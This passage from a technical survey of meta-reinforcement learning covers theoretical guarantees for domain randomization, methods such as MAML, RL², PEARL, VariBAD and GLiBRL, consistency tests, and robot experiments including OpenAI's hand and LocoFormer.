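The printed condition for this theorem is slightly too weak. It requires the trained policy's return to vary smoothly near the real environment, but not the oracle return. Suppose Left gives a reward of 1 in the real environment but almost never gives a reward in any environment the simulator draws, and Right never gives one. Training produces a policy that always plays Safe and gets 0.6 per step everywhere, so its return is smooth, but its gap to the oracle return in the real environment is still $0.4H$.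 The theorem holds if the oracle return varies smoothly too, though the bound then has a second term like $L\varepsilon$.

### Reducing the dependence on the number of members

Mutti and Tamar ask how much of the dependence on $M$ is unavoidable in separated families. They assume the agent knows every member exactly and plays many episodes in one of them. Elimination then has regret proportional to $M^2$ and to the logarithm of the number of episodes. They prove a lower bound proportional to $M$, so any method with logarithmic regret must get worse as the family grows. They state the result only up to some constant number of episodes, so it supports the claim about $M$ better than any claim about very long trials.

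Separation guarantees a test for each pair of members, but it doesn't guarantee tests that rule out many members at once. Mutti and Tamar show that regret can be much lower if such tests exist:

- If the members form clusters, the agent can identify the cluster and then search inside it. With 5 clusters of 20 members, the factor $M^2=10{,}000$ becomes $5^2+20^2=425$.
- If a test can always split the remaining candidates roughly in half, the number of rounds grows with $\log M$. About ten rounds are enough for 1,000 members.
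- If a few policies reveal the environment whichever member it is, the cost depends mainly on how many of those policies there are. Their example is a robot that lights a torch before it crosses unknown terrain in the dark.

A robot chef could face an enormous number of possible kitchens, but it can probably rule out nearly all of them by opening the cupboards and looking once.

An engineer can also improve the bound by changing the training weights. The argument for Lemma 1 holds for any weights and bounds the gap in member $i$ by $C/w_i$, so it helps to give more weight to environments that resemble the real one. Fickinger and colleagues study a method that chooses the weights from recorded data. It finds the distribution over simulator parameters that makes the recorded transitions most likely, then trains on it. If the data raise the real environment's weight from 1/405 to 1/2, the bound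 falls from $405C$ to $2C$.

The fitted distribution provably converges to the real parameters as the data grow, provided that the data can distinguish the real parameters from every alternative. If the recordings never include a slippery floor, for instance, they may leave the friction coefficient undetermined. When the method succeeds completely, the environment is no longer hidden at the start of deployment, and a memoryless policy is enough. Otherwise, the policy needs to learn during deployment whatever the earlier data couldn't determine.

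### Assumptions behind the guarantees

Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the exact best policy. Duff and Barto note in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that computing Bayes-optimal behaviour generally takes a prohibitive amount of computation, so real training finds something worse. By the argument for Lemma 1, if the trained policy's average return is $\eta$ below the best, its gap in a single member can be as large as $M(C+\eta)$. With 100 equally likely members, an average shortfall of one point could mean a shortfall of 100 points in one environment and none in the others. A good average score in simulation is therefore weak evidence of good performance in any particular environment.

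The guarantees for finite families also require the real environment to be a member of the family, and being close to the members isn't always enough. In an example from *SPiDR* (2025), a policy trained by domain randomization breaks a safety limit in the real environment, even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to that environment.

Chen and colleagues also assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot's motors usually accept any force within a range. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of balancing a pole on a moving cart, reports that every known bound on the sim-to-real gap of domain randomization requires at least a finite set of actions.

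The need for memory doesn't depend on that restriction. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers collections of linear systems that no fixed linear rule based on the current state can stabilise together, while a controller that also uses recent history can. A simpler case shows how this happens. Let $x_t$ be a robot's deviation from its path and $u_t$ its correction, with

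$$x_{t+1}=1.5\,x_t+b\,u_t ,$$

where $b$ is hidden and is either $+1$ or $-1$, as if someone might have wired the steering backwards. The rule $u_t=-kx_t$ shrinks the deviation when $b=+1$ only if $k$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, and when $b=-1$ only if $k$ is between −2.5 and −0.5. No value of $k$ works for both. A policy with memory can correct once, see which way the robot moved, and calculate $b$. If it starts with $u=-1.5x$ and the steering is backwards, the deviation triples, but the next correction removes it completely.

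## How policies are trained to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning runs two learning processes, one inside the other. Within a single trial, the inner loop uses the data the agent has gathered in its current MDP to produce a policy for that MDP. Over many trials, each in a newly drawn MDP, the outer loop changes the inner loop so that the policies it produces earn more reward. For the robot chef, the inner loop is the learning that happens in one house, and the outer loop runs in thousands of simulated kitchens before anyone buys the robot.

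In the notation of Beck and colleagues, the inner loop is a function

$$\phi=f_\theta(\mathcal D),$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the data from the current trial, $\phi$ is whatever changes during the trial, and $\theta$ is whatever only the outer loop can change. The main families of methods differ in what $\phi$ is. It can be the network's weights, the hidden state of a recurrent network, or an estimate of which MDP the agent is in.

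A trained learner can learn quickly after deployment, but training it takes far more data than training a single policy, and a learner fitted to one family of MDPs may do badly on MDPs outside that family.

### Which episodes count

The meta-learning objective adds up the returns of episodes $K+1$ to $N$ of a trial. At one extreme every episode counts, and at the other only the last one does:

$$\mathcal J_{\text{all}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{i\sim w}\Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N}G_n\Big],\qquad \mathcal J_{\text{last}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{i\sim w}\big[G_N\big].$$

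The choice of which episodes count can reverse the best first action. In the noisy version of the running example, the correct action for the environment gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. Suppose a trial consists of two one-step episodes. If both count, the best policy never explores, because Safe is narrowly better. If only the second counts, it always explores, because trying Left first raises the expected score from 0.6 to 0.68.

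Scoring only the last episode also leaves out any damage done earlier. Suppose a fourth action reveals the environment with certainty but has a reward of −100, as if the robot tore the cupboards off the wall to see inside. An agent that knows its environment earns 0.8 in the last episode, and $\mathcal J_{\text{last}}$ doesn't include the earlier −100, so training would favour tearing off the cupboards over trying Left.

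### Learning a starting point

Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), a method from 2017, uses an ordinary learning algorithm as its inner loop and learns only the weights from which that algorithm starts. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw several MDPs from the task distribution.
2. In each $M_i$, run the policy with the shared starting weights $\theta$ and estimate the gradient of its return.
3. Take one step along that gradient to get weights for this MDP, $\phi_i=\theta+\alpha\nabla J_i(\theta)$.
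4. Run the updated policy in the same MDP and measure its return, $J_i(\phi_i)$.
5. Change $\theta$ in the direction that raises the total of these later returns, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_iJ_i(\phi_i)$.

The step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how far each update goes. Domain randomization with a memoryless policy would skip the inner update, so the two methods have different objectives:

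$$\text{return now: }\max_\theta\sum_iw_iJ_i(\theta),\qquad\text{return after an update: }\max_\theta\sum_iw_iJ_i\big(\theta+\alpha\nabla J_i(\theta)\big).$$

In the original running example, which has no noise, the two objectives favour different policies. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score $z_a$ per action and plays action $a$ with probability $p_a=e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. The gradient of its expected reward $J$ with respect to $z_a$ is then $p_a(r_a-J)$, where $r_a$ is the reward for action $a$.

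Before any update, "Always Safe" has the best return, 0.6. Its gradient is zero in both environments because it never plays Left or Right, so an update leaves its return at 0.6. A policy that plays Left and Right with equal probability and never plays Safe starts with a return of 0.5. In A, its gradient is 0.25 for Left's score and −0.25 for Right's. With $\alpha=10$, one step puts Left's score 5 above Right's, so the policy plays Left with probability 0.993. In B, one step puts Right's score 5 above Left's. The MAML objective is higher for this second policy, even though its return before the update is lower.

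The preference depends on the size of the step. With $\alpha=0.5$, the same policy reaches only 0.56 after its update, and Safe is better. For small steps,

$$J_i\big(\theta+\alpha\nabla J_i(\theta)\big)\approx J_i(\theta)+\alpha\,\lVert\nabla J_i(\theta)\rVert^2 ,$$

so MAML maximises the return now plus a bonus for weights from which a small change would improve the return a lot.

A real agent has to estimate the gradient from its own episodes, and the estimate can miss useful information in them. The simplest estimator multiplies the reward by the direction that makes the chosen action more likely. If the agent is in A and tries Right, the reward is 0, so the estimated gradient is also 0 and the policy doesn't change, even though that single reward is enough to identify the environment. After a single one-step episode, an agent using this estimator earns about 0.75 on average, while an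 agent with memory would earn 1. Subtracting a reference level of 0.5 from the reward fixes the problem in this example, because a reward of 0 then makes Right less likely.

In larger problems the estimates remain noisy, and gradient-based methods usually need several episodes to adapt. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot learning which objects in a kitchen are hot. A gradient-based learner may touch the stove several times before its estimate is good enough, whereas a policy with memory can learn to touch it only once.

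The outer loop is hard to estimate too. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta J_i(\phi_i)=\big(I+\alpha\nabla^2J_i(\theta)\big)\,\nabla J_i(\phi_i),$$

which contains second derivatives of the return. A cheaper first-order version of MAML drops them. When the inner update uses sampled episodes, another term appears, because $\theta$ also determines which data the agent collects before the update. That term gives the starting policy credit for informative exploration. Many implementations leave it out, which biases the gradient, but Beck and colleagues report that the unbiased estimate is often so noisy that it works less well.

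### Learned simulators as the family

An engineer who has no reliable simulator can learn one from recorded data, but a policy trained in the learned simulator will exploit its errors. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization*, Clavera, Rothfuss and colleagues (2018) train several models of the same environment and treat them as an environment family. Each model is a neural network that predicts how the state will change after an action. The networks start from different random weights and learn from different random subsets of the data, so their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. All the models share the same known reward function.

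The method, MB-MPO, alternates between real and simulated experience:

1. Collect data in the real environment, at first with random actions and later with the policies adapted to each model.
2. Retrain all the models on the data so far.
3. Use MAML to find starting weights from which one gradient step gives a good policy in any of the models.
4. Return to step 1 until the policy works well in the real environment.

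The tests of MB-MPO used six robot-control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that stood in for the real environment. With five models, each round used 4,000 steps from MuJoCo and 100,000 simulated by the models. On the locomotion tasks, MB-MPO matched the final performance of four algorithms that don't learn a model, using between a tenth and a hundredth of their data, or 30 to 90 minutes of robot time.

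Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the inner update and leaves ordinary domain randomization over the learned models. Clavera and colleagues compared the two on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with episodes of 1,000 steps, over which prediction errors accumulate. With the update, all three training runs reached the maximum return. Without it, the runs were unstable. Some got stuck, and some lost good behaviour they had already learned. Three runs is a small sample, but the difference is large.

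The evaluated policy used the starting weights, before any update. It had no memory and did not adapt to the test environment. These results therefore show that training for adaptation can produce a better fixed policy, but not that the policy gained anything from learning during deployment.

Clavera and colleagues' explanation for the benefit is that the starting policy learns what the models agree on and the update handles the rest. They checked this in a small task where a point moves around a square. As the explanation predicts, the update changed the policy most where the models disagreed most. Collecting data with the adapted policies also helped, by 12% on one task and 11% on another, probably because each adapted policy exploits the errors of its own model and so gathers data where that model is wrong.

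### Learning to use memory

RL², the recurrent network of Duan and colleagues, has no hand-written update rule. Its weights are $\theta$, its hidden state is $\phi$, and it learns how to change the hidden state:

$$\phi_t=f_\theta(\phi_{t-1},s_t,a_{t-1},r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t,\phi_t).$$

Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw an MDP and clear the hidden state.
2. Run the network through every episode of the trial. It updates its hidden state at each step and keeps it between episodes.
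3. When the trial ends, use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights so as to raise the total reward over the whole trial.

The outer loop treats a trial as one long episode, so it needs no separate method for teaching exploration. In the running example, trials that begin with Left have a higher total reward once the network has learned to respond to the result. The algorithm then makes Left more likely on the first step, as it would any action that leads to more reward later. The hidden state only needs to store whether Left gave a reward.

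If each trial is a single episode, RL² is domain randomization with a history-dependent policy. For example, an engineer might redraw a simulator's friction before each episode and train a recurrent policy. If friction affects which actions are best and the policy can infer it from the robot's movements, the highest-scoring policy will adapt within each episode, even if the engineer wanted only a robust policy.

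A transformer can replace the recurrent network. It uses earlier steps directly, weighting them by their relevance to the current one, rather than summarising them in a hidden state of fixed size. The computation required grows with the length of the history, so many implementations keep only the most recent steps. A cooking robot with such a memory could lose track of where the salt is if it hasn't needed any for a while. A recurrent network uses a constant amount of computation per step, but it is difficult to train to retain information over long periods.

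### Learning a belief

In RL², the agent learns what to remember through training alone. In theory, an agent needs only its current state and its belief about which MDP it is in. Task-inference methods therefore train part of the system to estimate that belief. The exact belief is usually intractable to compute, so PEARL and VariBAD, both from 2019, learn an approximation. Each learns to encode the MDP as a short vector $z$ and represents the belief as a normal distribution over $z$.

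PEARL computes a separate normal distribution from each transition $c_t=(s_t,a_t,r_t,s_{t+1})$ and multiplies them together:

$$q(z\mid\mathcal D)\propto\prod_t\mathcal N\big(z;\mu_\theta(c_t),\sigma^2_\theta(c_t)\big).$$

The belief narrows as transitions accumulate and doesn't depend on their order. PEARL then draws one value of $z$ from the belief and gives it to the policy. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which MixTS is also based on. The policy again acts on a single guess, without information about how uncertain the belief is.

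VariBAD gives the policy the mean and variance of the belief, so in principle the policy can explore when it is uncertain or hedge when there is too little time left to explore. A recurrent network, the encoder, computes the belief $q$ from the history. Another network, the decoder, uses $z$ to predict states and rewards. Training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\Big[\sum_t\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z)+\log p(r_t\mid s_t,a_t,z)\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p\big).$$

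The sum covers the whole trial, so an early belief has to predict steps that haven't happened yet. The last term measures how far the belief is from a prior $p$ and discourages the encoder from becoming more certain than the data justify.

When the designer has a label identifying each training environment, the encoder can learn to predict that label directly. But the label may contain irrelevant details. Beck and colleagues mention the amount of oxygen in a kitchen, which does not affect how a robot should cook. One remedy is to first train a policy that sees the label, then learn which parts of the label it uses and train the encoder to infer only those.

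Reusing that informed policy in deployment is riskier, because it never needed to explore during training. In the running example, it would play Left in A and Right in B, but nothing in its training would teach it about Safe or what to do when A and B are equally likely.

#### Exact updates

By Bayes' rule, the prior should enter the belief once, but, as You and Kurniawati point out, PEARL's product of $N$ single-observation beliefs contains it $N$ times. Suppose the environment is either A or B, the prior probability of A is 0.9, and the agent makes two observations that carry no information about which it is. The belief in A should stay at 0.9, but multiplying the two single-observation beliefs and rescaling gives $0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) \approx 0.988$. A network could learn to correct for the extra priors, but the right correction depends on the number of observations, so its training target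 keeps changing.

GLiBRL avoids the approximation by making the last step of the model linear. A neural network turns each transition into a list of features, and the model predicts rewards and next states as weighted sums of those features. The weights differ between MDPs, and the agent starts with a prior over them. For models of this form, the agent can apply Bayes' rule exactly, updating its belief one observation at a time. During deployment, the neural networks stay fixed and only the belief about the weights changes.

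The robot whose steering might be wired backwards is a one-weight example. Its deviation follows $x_{t+1}=1.5x_t+bu_t$, where $u_t$ is the correction and $b$ is unknown. Suppose the prior for $b$ is a normal distribution with mean $m=0$ and precision (one over the variance) $\lambda=1$, and measurements have noise of variance 1. After the robot observes $y_t=x_{t+1}-1.5x_t$, the new belief has

$$\lambda'=\lambda+u_t^2,\qquad m'=\frac{\lambda m+u_ty_t}{\lambda+u_t^2}.$$

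If the steering is backwards and the measurement happens to be accurate, a correction of 1 moves the estimate of $b$ from 0 to −0.5, while a correction of 3 moves it from 0 to −0.9. The robot therefore learns more from a larger correction. GLiBRL also learns the size of the noise, which this example takes as known.

GLiBRL's policy receives the means of these beliefs. The mean alone doesn't distinguish a weight that the agent has measured as zero from one that it hasn't measured yet, and only the second calls for exploration. GLiBRL nevertheless had the best combined test scores among nine methods, including MAML, RL², PEARL and VariBAD, in experiments by You and Kurniawati on two families of robot-control benchmarks.

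#### A transformer that ignores actions

VariBAD also differs from PEARL in that the policy's training signal doesn't reach the encoder. In *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) defend this separation, arguing that policy gradients are noisy and would tie the belief to whatever the policy currently does. Their method, CRAFT, also removes actions from the encoder's input. A transformer infers the task from states and rewards alone, which is meant to let the same encoder work with different policies.

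The running example has only one state, and a reward of 1 can come from Left in A or from Right in B, so the reward doesn't distinguish the two environments without the action. If the policy always opened with Left, the encoder could learn that a first reward of 1 means A, but it would then depend on that policy, which CRAFT is meant to avoid. Ignoring actions is probably less harmful for a robot arm, because successive positions reveal most of what the arm did. Soufi Enavati and colleagues tested CRAFT on simulated arms and report faster adaptation than earlier methods that infer a task from its history.

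### How close training comes to the Bayes-optimal policy

The Bayes-optimal policy is the best possible solution to RL²'s objective, but training may not find it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) reviews experiments in which RL² learned Bayes-optimal behaviour on simple tasks such as choosing among slot machines. The experiments also indicated that the Bayes-optimal policy is a fixed point of training, which means that training stays there once it arrives. The experimenters had to design these tasks so that they could calculate the optimal policy and compare it with the learned one. Nobody can calculate the optimal policy for larger problems, so there is no comparable check.

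VariBAD also comes close to the best possible return in a small grid world where the agent has to search for a hidden goal. Hoppmann and Scholz report that it falls at most 14% short, even on its worst task.

RL² does much worse on many larger control problems. Hoppmann and Scholz describe its final performance on simulated locomotion and Meta-World's robot-arm tasks as very poor. It improves a little early in training and then hardly at all. They suggest that one recurrent network may have trouble representing the different strategies that a varied family of tasks requires.

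Hoppmann and Scholz's account is not entirely consistent, however. On a task where the half-cheetah must run at an unknown target speed, they report an average return of about −25 for RL² from the first episode, level with VariBAD and with TrMRL, a transformer-based version of RL². MAML got −150. So the weakness doesn't extend to every control task. They also compare results from papers that used different benchmarks and measures, which they acknowledge makes the methods hard to rank.

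Some of RL²'s weakness may come from the outer-loop algorithm used to train it. RL² was originally trained with TRPO, and later work got better results from the same kind of network with PPO, a newer algorithm. A poor score for RL² may mean only that training didn't find the best policy. The same is true of the history-dependent solvers that Su and Petrik tested.

### Consistency

A learner is consistent if, given unlimited data, it finds an optimal policy for any task, including tasks unlike those in its training. A recurrent policy with frozen weights has no such guarantee. Suppose RL² has learned the best policy for A and B, and then faces a new environment C, where Left and Right both give a reward of 0 and Safe still gives 0.6. It tries Left, gets 0, and plays Right for the rest of the trial, as it would in B. More data don't help, because its training never taught it to switch actions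 when Right also gives 0.

Researchers usually class MAML as consistent because its inner loop is a general learning algorithm that can keep running. The label is loose, since policy gradients with neural networks are not guaranteed to reach the optimum. MAML can fail in C as well. The starting policy that suited MAML in the running example never plays Safe, so every reward is 0 and so is the estimated gradient. MAML would recover if that policy occasionally played Safe.

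Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested whether the theoretical label predicts what happens with a large but limited amount of data. They trained each learner on one set of tasks, let it adapt to a task outside that set, and compared it with the same kind of agent trained on the new task from scratch. Their consistency score is

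$$c=\frac{R_{\text{adapted}}-R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}}-R_{\text{untrained}}},$$

where $R$ is the return on the new task. A score of 1 means that the adapted agent ends up as good as one trained from scratch, and 0 means that it is no better than a network with random weights.

In the navigation tasks, the agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on the edge. The training goals are in one quarter of the circle and the test goals are in another. In the speed tasks, the half-cheetah has to run at speeds outside its training range, including backwards. In the last two columns, the reward changes from one for matching a speed to one for running in a direction, or the robot changes between the half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant". Xiong and colleagues tested RL² and VariBAD with frozen weights and with continued gradient updates to the whole system.

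| Method | Navigation | Navigation, reward only near the goal | Running speed | Speed to direction | Cheetah to ant and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², frozen | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², with updates | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, frozen | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, with updates | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

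The frozen methods mostly fail to adapt, and on navigation they do worse than an untrained network. The reward there is minus the distance to the goal, so an agent that stays near the centre, about 1 unit from the goal, scores better than one that heads for the opposite edge and ends up 2 units away. Continued updates recover much of the lost performance, and VariBAD with updates performs about as well as MAML on most of the tasks. Letting the weights keep changing can therefore largely restore consistency, so consistency is not a fixed property of a network.

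MAML scores 0.00 in the third column for the same reason it fails in C. It searches only the part of the circle where it found goals in training and receives no reward there, so it has no reward signal for its gradient updates.

A score near 1 is also weak evidence that meta-learning helped, since an agent that forgot all its training and started again would get 1. The benefit would have to be speed, which Xiong and colleagues measured separately by comparing how long the adapted agent and the one trained from scratch took to reach their best returns. Adaptation was generally faster and more successful when the new tasks resembled the old ones, and for some pairs of tasks earlier training slowed the agent down.

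How MAML compares with RL² also depends on the amount of data. Hoppmann and Scholz review results in which agents had only a few episodes to adapt to half-cheetah tasks outside the training range. RL² scored about −150 and MAML no better than −400. MAML can keep improving long after a network with frozen weights has stopped, but this helps little when a trial lasts only three episodes.

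## Experiments on adaptation across environments

Training a recurrent policy in a randomised simulator is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, even when that isn't the intention. Several robotics groups did this before 2020, mainly to get policies to work outside the simulator. But a policy can work on a new robot without adapting to it. Testing for adaptation requires knowing which properties of the environment the policy couldn't observe, and comparing it with two controls: a policy without memory and a policy trained without variation in the environment. The early robot experiments included both controls, but most of the larger ones since then have compared different kinds of memory.

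### Pushing a puck and turning a block

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters, such as the masses of the arm's links and the puck's friction, and did not give the policy any of their values. They compared an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with feedforward networks, which have no memory of their own. One of the feedforward networks also received the last eight states and actions as input.

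| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Attempts on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Feedforward, with eight steps of history | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Feedforward | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Feedforward, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Most of the success on the real arm came from randomisation, which raised the feedforward policy's success rate from 0% to 67%. Adding memory with an LSTM raised it another 22 points, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from few attempts. The LSTM succeeded in 25 of 28 and the feedforward policy in 8 of 12. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large in the LSTM's favour would still appear about one time in ten. In simulation, where each policy made 100 attempts, the gap was 8 points.

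Memory can also help a policy that learns nothing about its environment, because averaging several noisy sensor readings gives a better estimate of the puck's position than the latest reading alone. This may have helped the LSTM of Peng and colleagues, who retrained it with one source of variation removed at a time. Its success rate on the real arm fell to 25% without sensor noise in training, to 29% with a fixed interval between actions, and to 48% with fixed puck friction. Friction stays the same for a whole episode, so a policy can learn it, whereas the noise and the intervals change at every step.

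In another test, a packet of crisps stuck under the puck changed its friction, and the LSTM policy still succeeded 91% of the time. Peng and colleagues don't report this test for the feedforward policy. The LSTM may have adapted to the new friction, or it may have learned a way of pushing that works at almost any friction.

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) applied the same method to a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI. The hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. Its score was the number of consecutive successes before it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50. The simulator drew physical parameters such as friction at the start of each episode and held them fixed. Each policy had ten attempts on the real hand.

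| Policy | Randomisation in training | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Everything | 13 | 18.8 |
| LSTM | Everything except physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| LSTM | Nothing | 0 | 1.1 |
| Feedforward (two versions) | Everything | 3 and 3.5 | 4.6 and 4.7 |

Policies with memory that were trained without variation achieved almost nothing, and feedforward policies trained with variation did only slightly better. The evidence that variation helps is stronger than the evidence that memory helps, because Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the policies with memory, trained with and without variation, in the same period and alternated between the two. They tested the feedforward policies at other times, on a robot hand that kept breaking and changed slightly with each repair.

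Such changes can have a large effect. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) put the same LSTM policy back on the hand after a year of hardware changes, and its median score fell from 13 to 2, lower than either feedforward policy had scored in 2018. Comparing the LSTM and feedforward policies is more reliable in simulation, where hardware doesn't wear out. The LSTM did better there too, but each network was trained only once.

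The policy also didn't receive the block's velocity. An LSTM can estimate velocity from successive positions and a feedforward network can't, so the LSTM might have done better for that reason alone. However, Andrychowicz and colleagues report that without randomisation the two kinds of network learned the task equally well and equally fast, so the current observation was enough to control a hand whose physics didn't vary. This rules out the velocity explanation fairly well. But turning off randomisation removed the sensor noise and delays as well as the varied physics, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the LSTM's advantage came from filtering noise.

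### Erasing the policy's memory

Akkaya and colleagues moved from the block to a Rubik's cube, using automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of each simulator parameter as the policy improves. On the block task, a policy trained with hand-tuned ranges achieved a median of 1 success on the real hand, while one trained for the same time with the wider automatic ranges achieved 11.5, although the two scored about the same in simulation. The best cube policy solved a full scramble in two of ten attempts when the cube had sensors inside, and in none when the policy relied on cameras alone.

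All of these policies had memory, so the scores don't show whether the policy was learning anything about the particular hand and cube. Akkaya and colleagues tested that separately, in 10,000 simulated runs in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. After the 10th and 30th flips they did one of the following:

- erased the network's memory and left the physics alone;
- redrew the physics and left the memory alone;
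- disabled a randomly chosen joint of the hand.

Without interference, the time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds over the run and settled at roughly 4 seconds. After an erasure, the next flip took much longer, and then the times fell again.

The slowdown shows that the policy was using its memory, since the weights, the physics and the position of the cube were all the same as a moment before. The memory may have held an estimate of the cube's size and friction, which adaptation requires, but it could also have held the cube's velocity or which movement the fingers were in the middle of. An empty memory halfway through a run was probably also outside the training distribution, because in training the memory was empty only at the start.

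The 1.6 seconds also overstates the learning, because each run starts with the cube in a random position and some of the early improvement comes from getting a better grip. Akkaya and colleagues give this as the reason the slowdown after an erasure is smaller than the one at the start.

Failure rates are weaker evidence of adaptation than flip times. They also fell during a run and jumped when the physics changed, but selection can produce this pattern without any learning. Suppose half of the simulated cubes slip out of the hand on 10% of flips and the other half never do. The failure rate is 5% at first. After twenty flips, most runs with a slippery cube have ended, and the rate among the remaining runs is about 1%. Redrawing the physics brings slippery cubes back, so the rate jumps to 5% and falls again. Akkaya and colleagues avoid this problem for flip times by counting only the runs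 that reached 50 flips.

A joint that broke partway through a run also caused longer-lasting problems than one that was broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy may have formed an estimate of the hand that it could no longer revise, or that it may have had less time with the broken joint. The first explanation is plausible. In the running example, if the environment never changes during training, a policy that has identified it as A gains nothing by continuing to check.

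They also trained a small separate network to read the physical parameters from the policy's memory. At the start of a run, it did no better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. After a few seconds, it was right more than 80% of the time about whether the cube was larger than average, but only 50–60% of the time for mass. So the memory came to hold information about the environment, though this doesn't prove that the policy used it. For example, a large cube pushes the fingers apart, so any record of the fingers' positions would reveal its size.

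### Thousands of robots and billions of tasks

Repeating the same task from the start removes several of these difficulties. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task has rules, some of which are hidden. For example, a yellow sphere might turn into a purple cube when it comes near a black cube. AdA sees the world through a camera and receives a reward only while the goal is satisfied.

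In training, AdA played each task for one to six episodes and kept its memory between them. It was then tested on 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution, with up to 13 episodes per task and only the last one scored. Extra episodes raised the score on more than 80% of the tasks. Every episode lasted a fixed time and started from the same state, apart from the direction AdA faced, so a better starting position or the loss of difficult runs can't explain the improvement. AdA's weights were frozen, so the information must have passed through its memory.

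The team also trained a control agent on single episodes only. AdA scored as well as the control when both had just one episode, so learning to adapt hadn't made its first attempt worse. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores.

Experiments on AdA's memory compared architectures of the same total size. A GRU, a kind of recurrent network, did not learn to adapt in this world. A transformer did best, and a recurrent network that could look up its own stored activations did nearly as well. Lengthening the memory also helped, even beyond the length of a whole trial. Enlarging the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion raised scores most on the tasks where AdA was weakest.

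Robotics groups still train recurrent policies much as OpenAI did in 2018. *DexHOT* (2026), for instance, trains an LSTM to control a hand in 524,288 simulated environments with randomised masses, friction and joint stiffness. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the robotics company Skild AI, randomises the robot's whole body. It trains one transformer to make about 100,000 generated robots walk or roll, including two-legged and four-legged designs, some with wheels. The policy's inputs don't specify which body it controls. A six-layer version can use up to 18 seconds of history, including earlier falls.

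They tested it in simulation on models of ten real robots that were not in the training set, with 1,000 environments for each. A score of 1 means the robot reached its goal. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, was the hardest of the ten.

| Policy | Is it told the robot's body? | Average score | Score on TRON1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer | No | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | No | 0.98 | 0.96 |
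| GRU | No | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer with 64 steps of history | Yes | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Transformer trained on the robot itself | Not needed | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The GRU also had memory, so its low score is evidence about which networks can be trained on such a varied family. This result matches what DeepMind found with AdA. The LSTMs that successfully controlled OpenAI's robot hand were trained on much less variety, with a single hand and one kind of object at a time.

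The transformer with a short history did worse than LocoFormer even though it was given a description of the robot's body, which suggests that a second or so of experience is too little for adaptation. But a description of an unfamiliar body can also mislead a network, and one robot, TRON1, accounts for much of the gap. Without TRON1, the averages are 0.97 for LocoFormer and 0.86 for the transformer.

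Five seconds of practice improved LocoFormer's score by 0.09 on TRON1 but by an average of only 0.01 on the other nine robots. The gain on those nine may be small because LocoFormer adapts within the first seconds of the scored run, or because one way of moving suits most of these robots. Testing a policy without memory could have distinguished between these explanations, but Liu and colleagues didn't do so.

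Their demonstrations on real robots suggest adaptation, but they come without success rates. When they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forward and then learned within 2–3 seconds to walk on the other three legs. A policy that only reacts to the robot's current tilt might do something similar. Better evidence comes from a robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors, which fell on its first attempt and was walking steadily by its third. A policy that started afresh on each attempt would not be expected to improve.

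### Small MDPs with known solutions

One experiment in *RL²* compared a trained recurrent network with algorithms that theorists designed for unknown environments, using small, randomly generated MDPs with ten states and five actions. The network beat these algorithms by a large margin with few episodes per MDP but fell behind them with many. Duan and colleagues suggest that longer trials make the outer loop's problem harder to solve.

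The advantage with little data probably comes from what the network learned about the family during training. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) gives a meta-trained transformer and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the same recorded experience. The transformer chooses better actions, even in states that don't appear in the record. Training had already taught it regularities that hold across the family, such as which action undoes another, whereas Q-learning starts without them.

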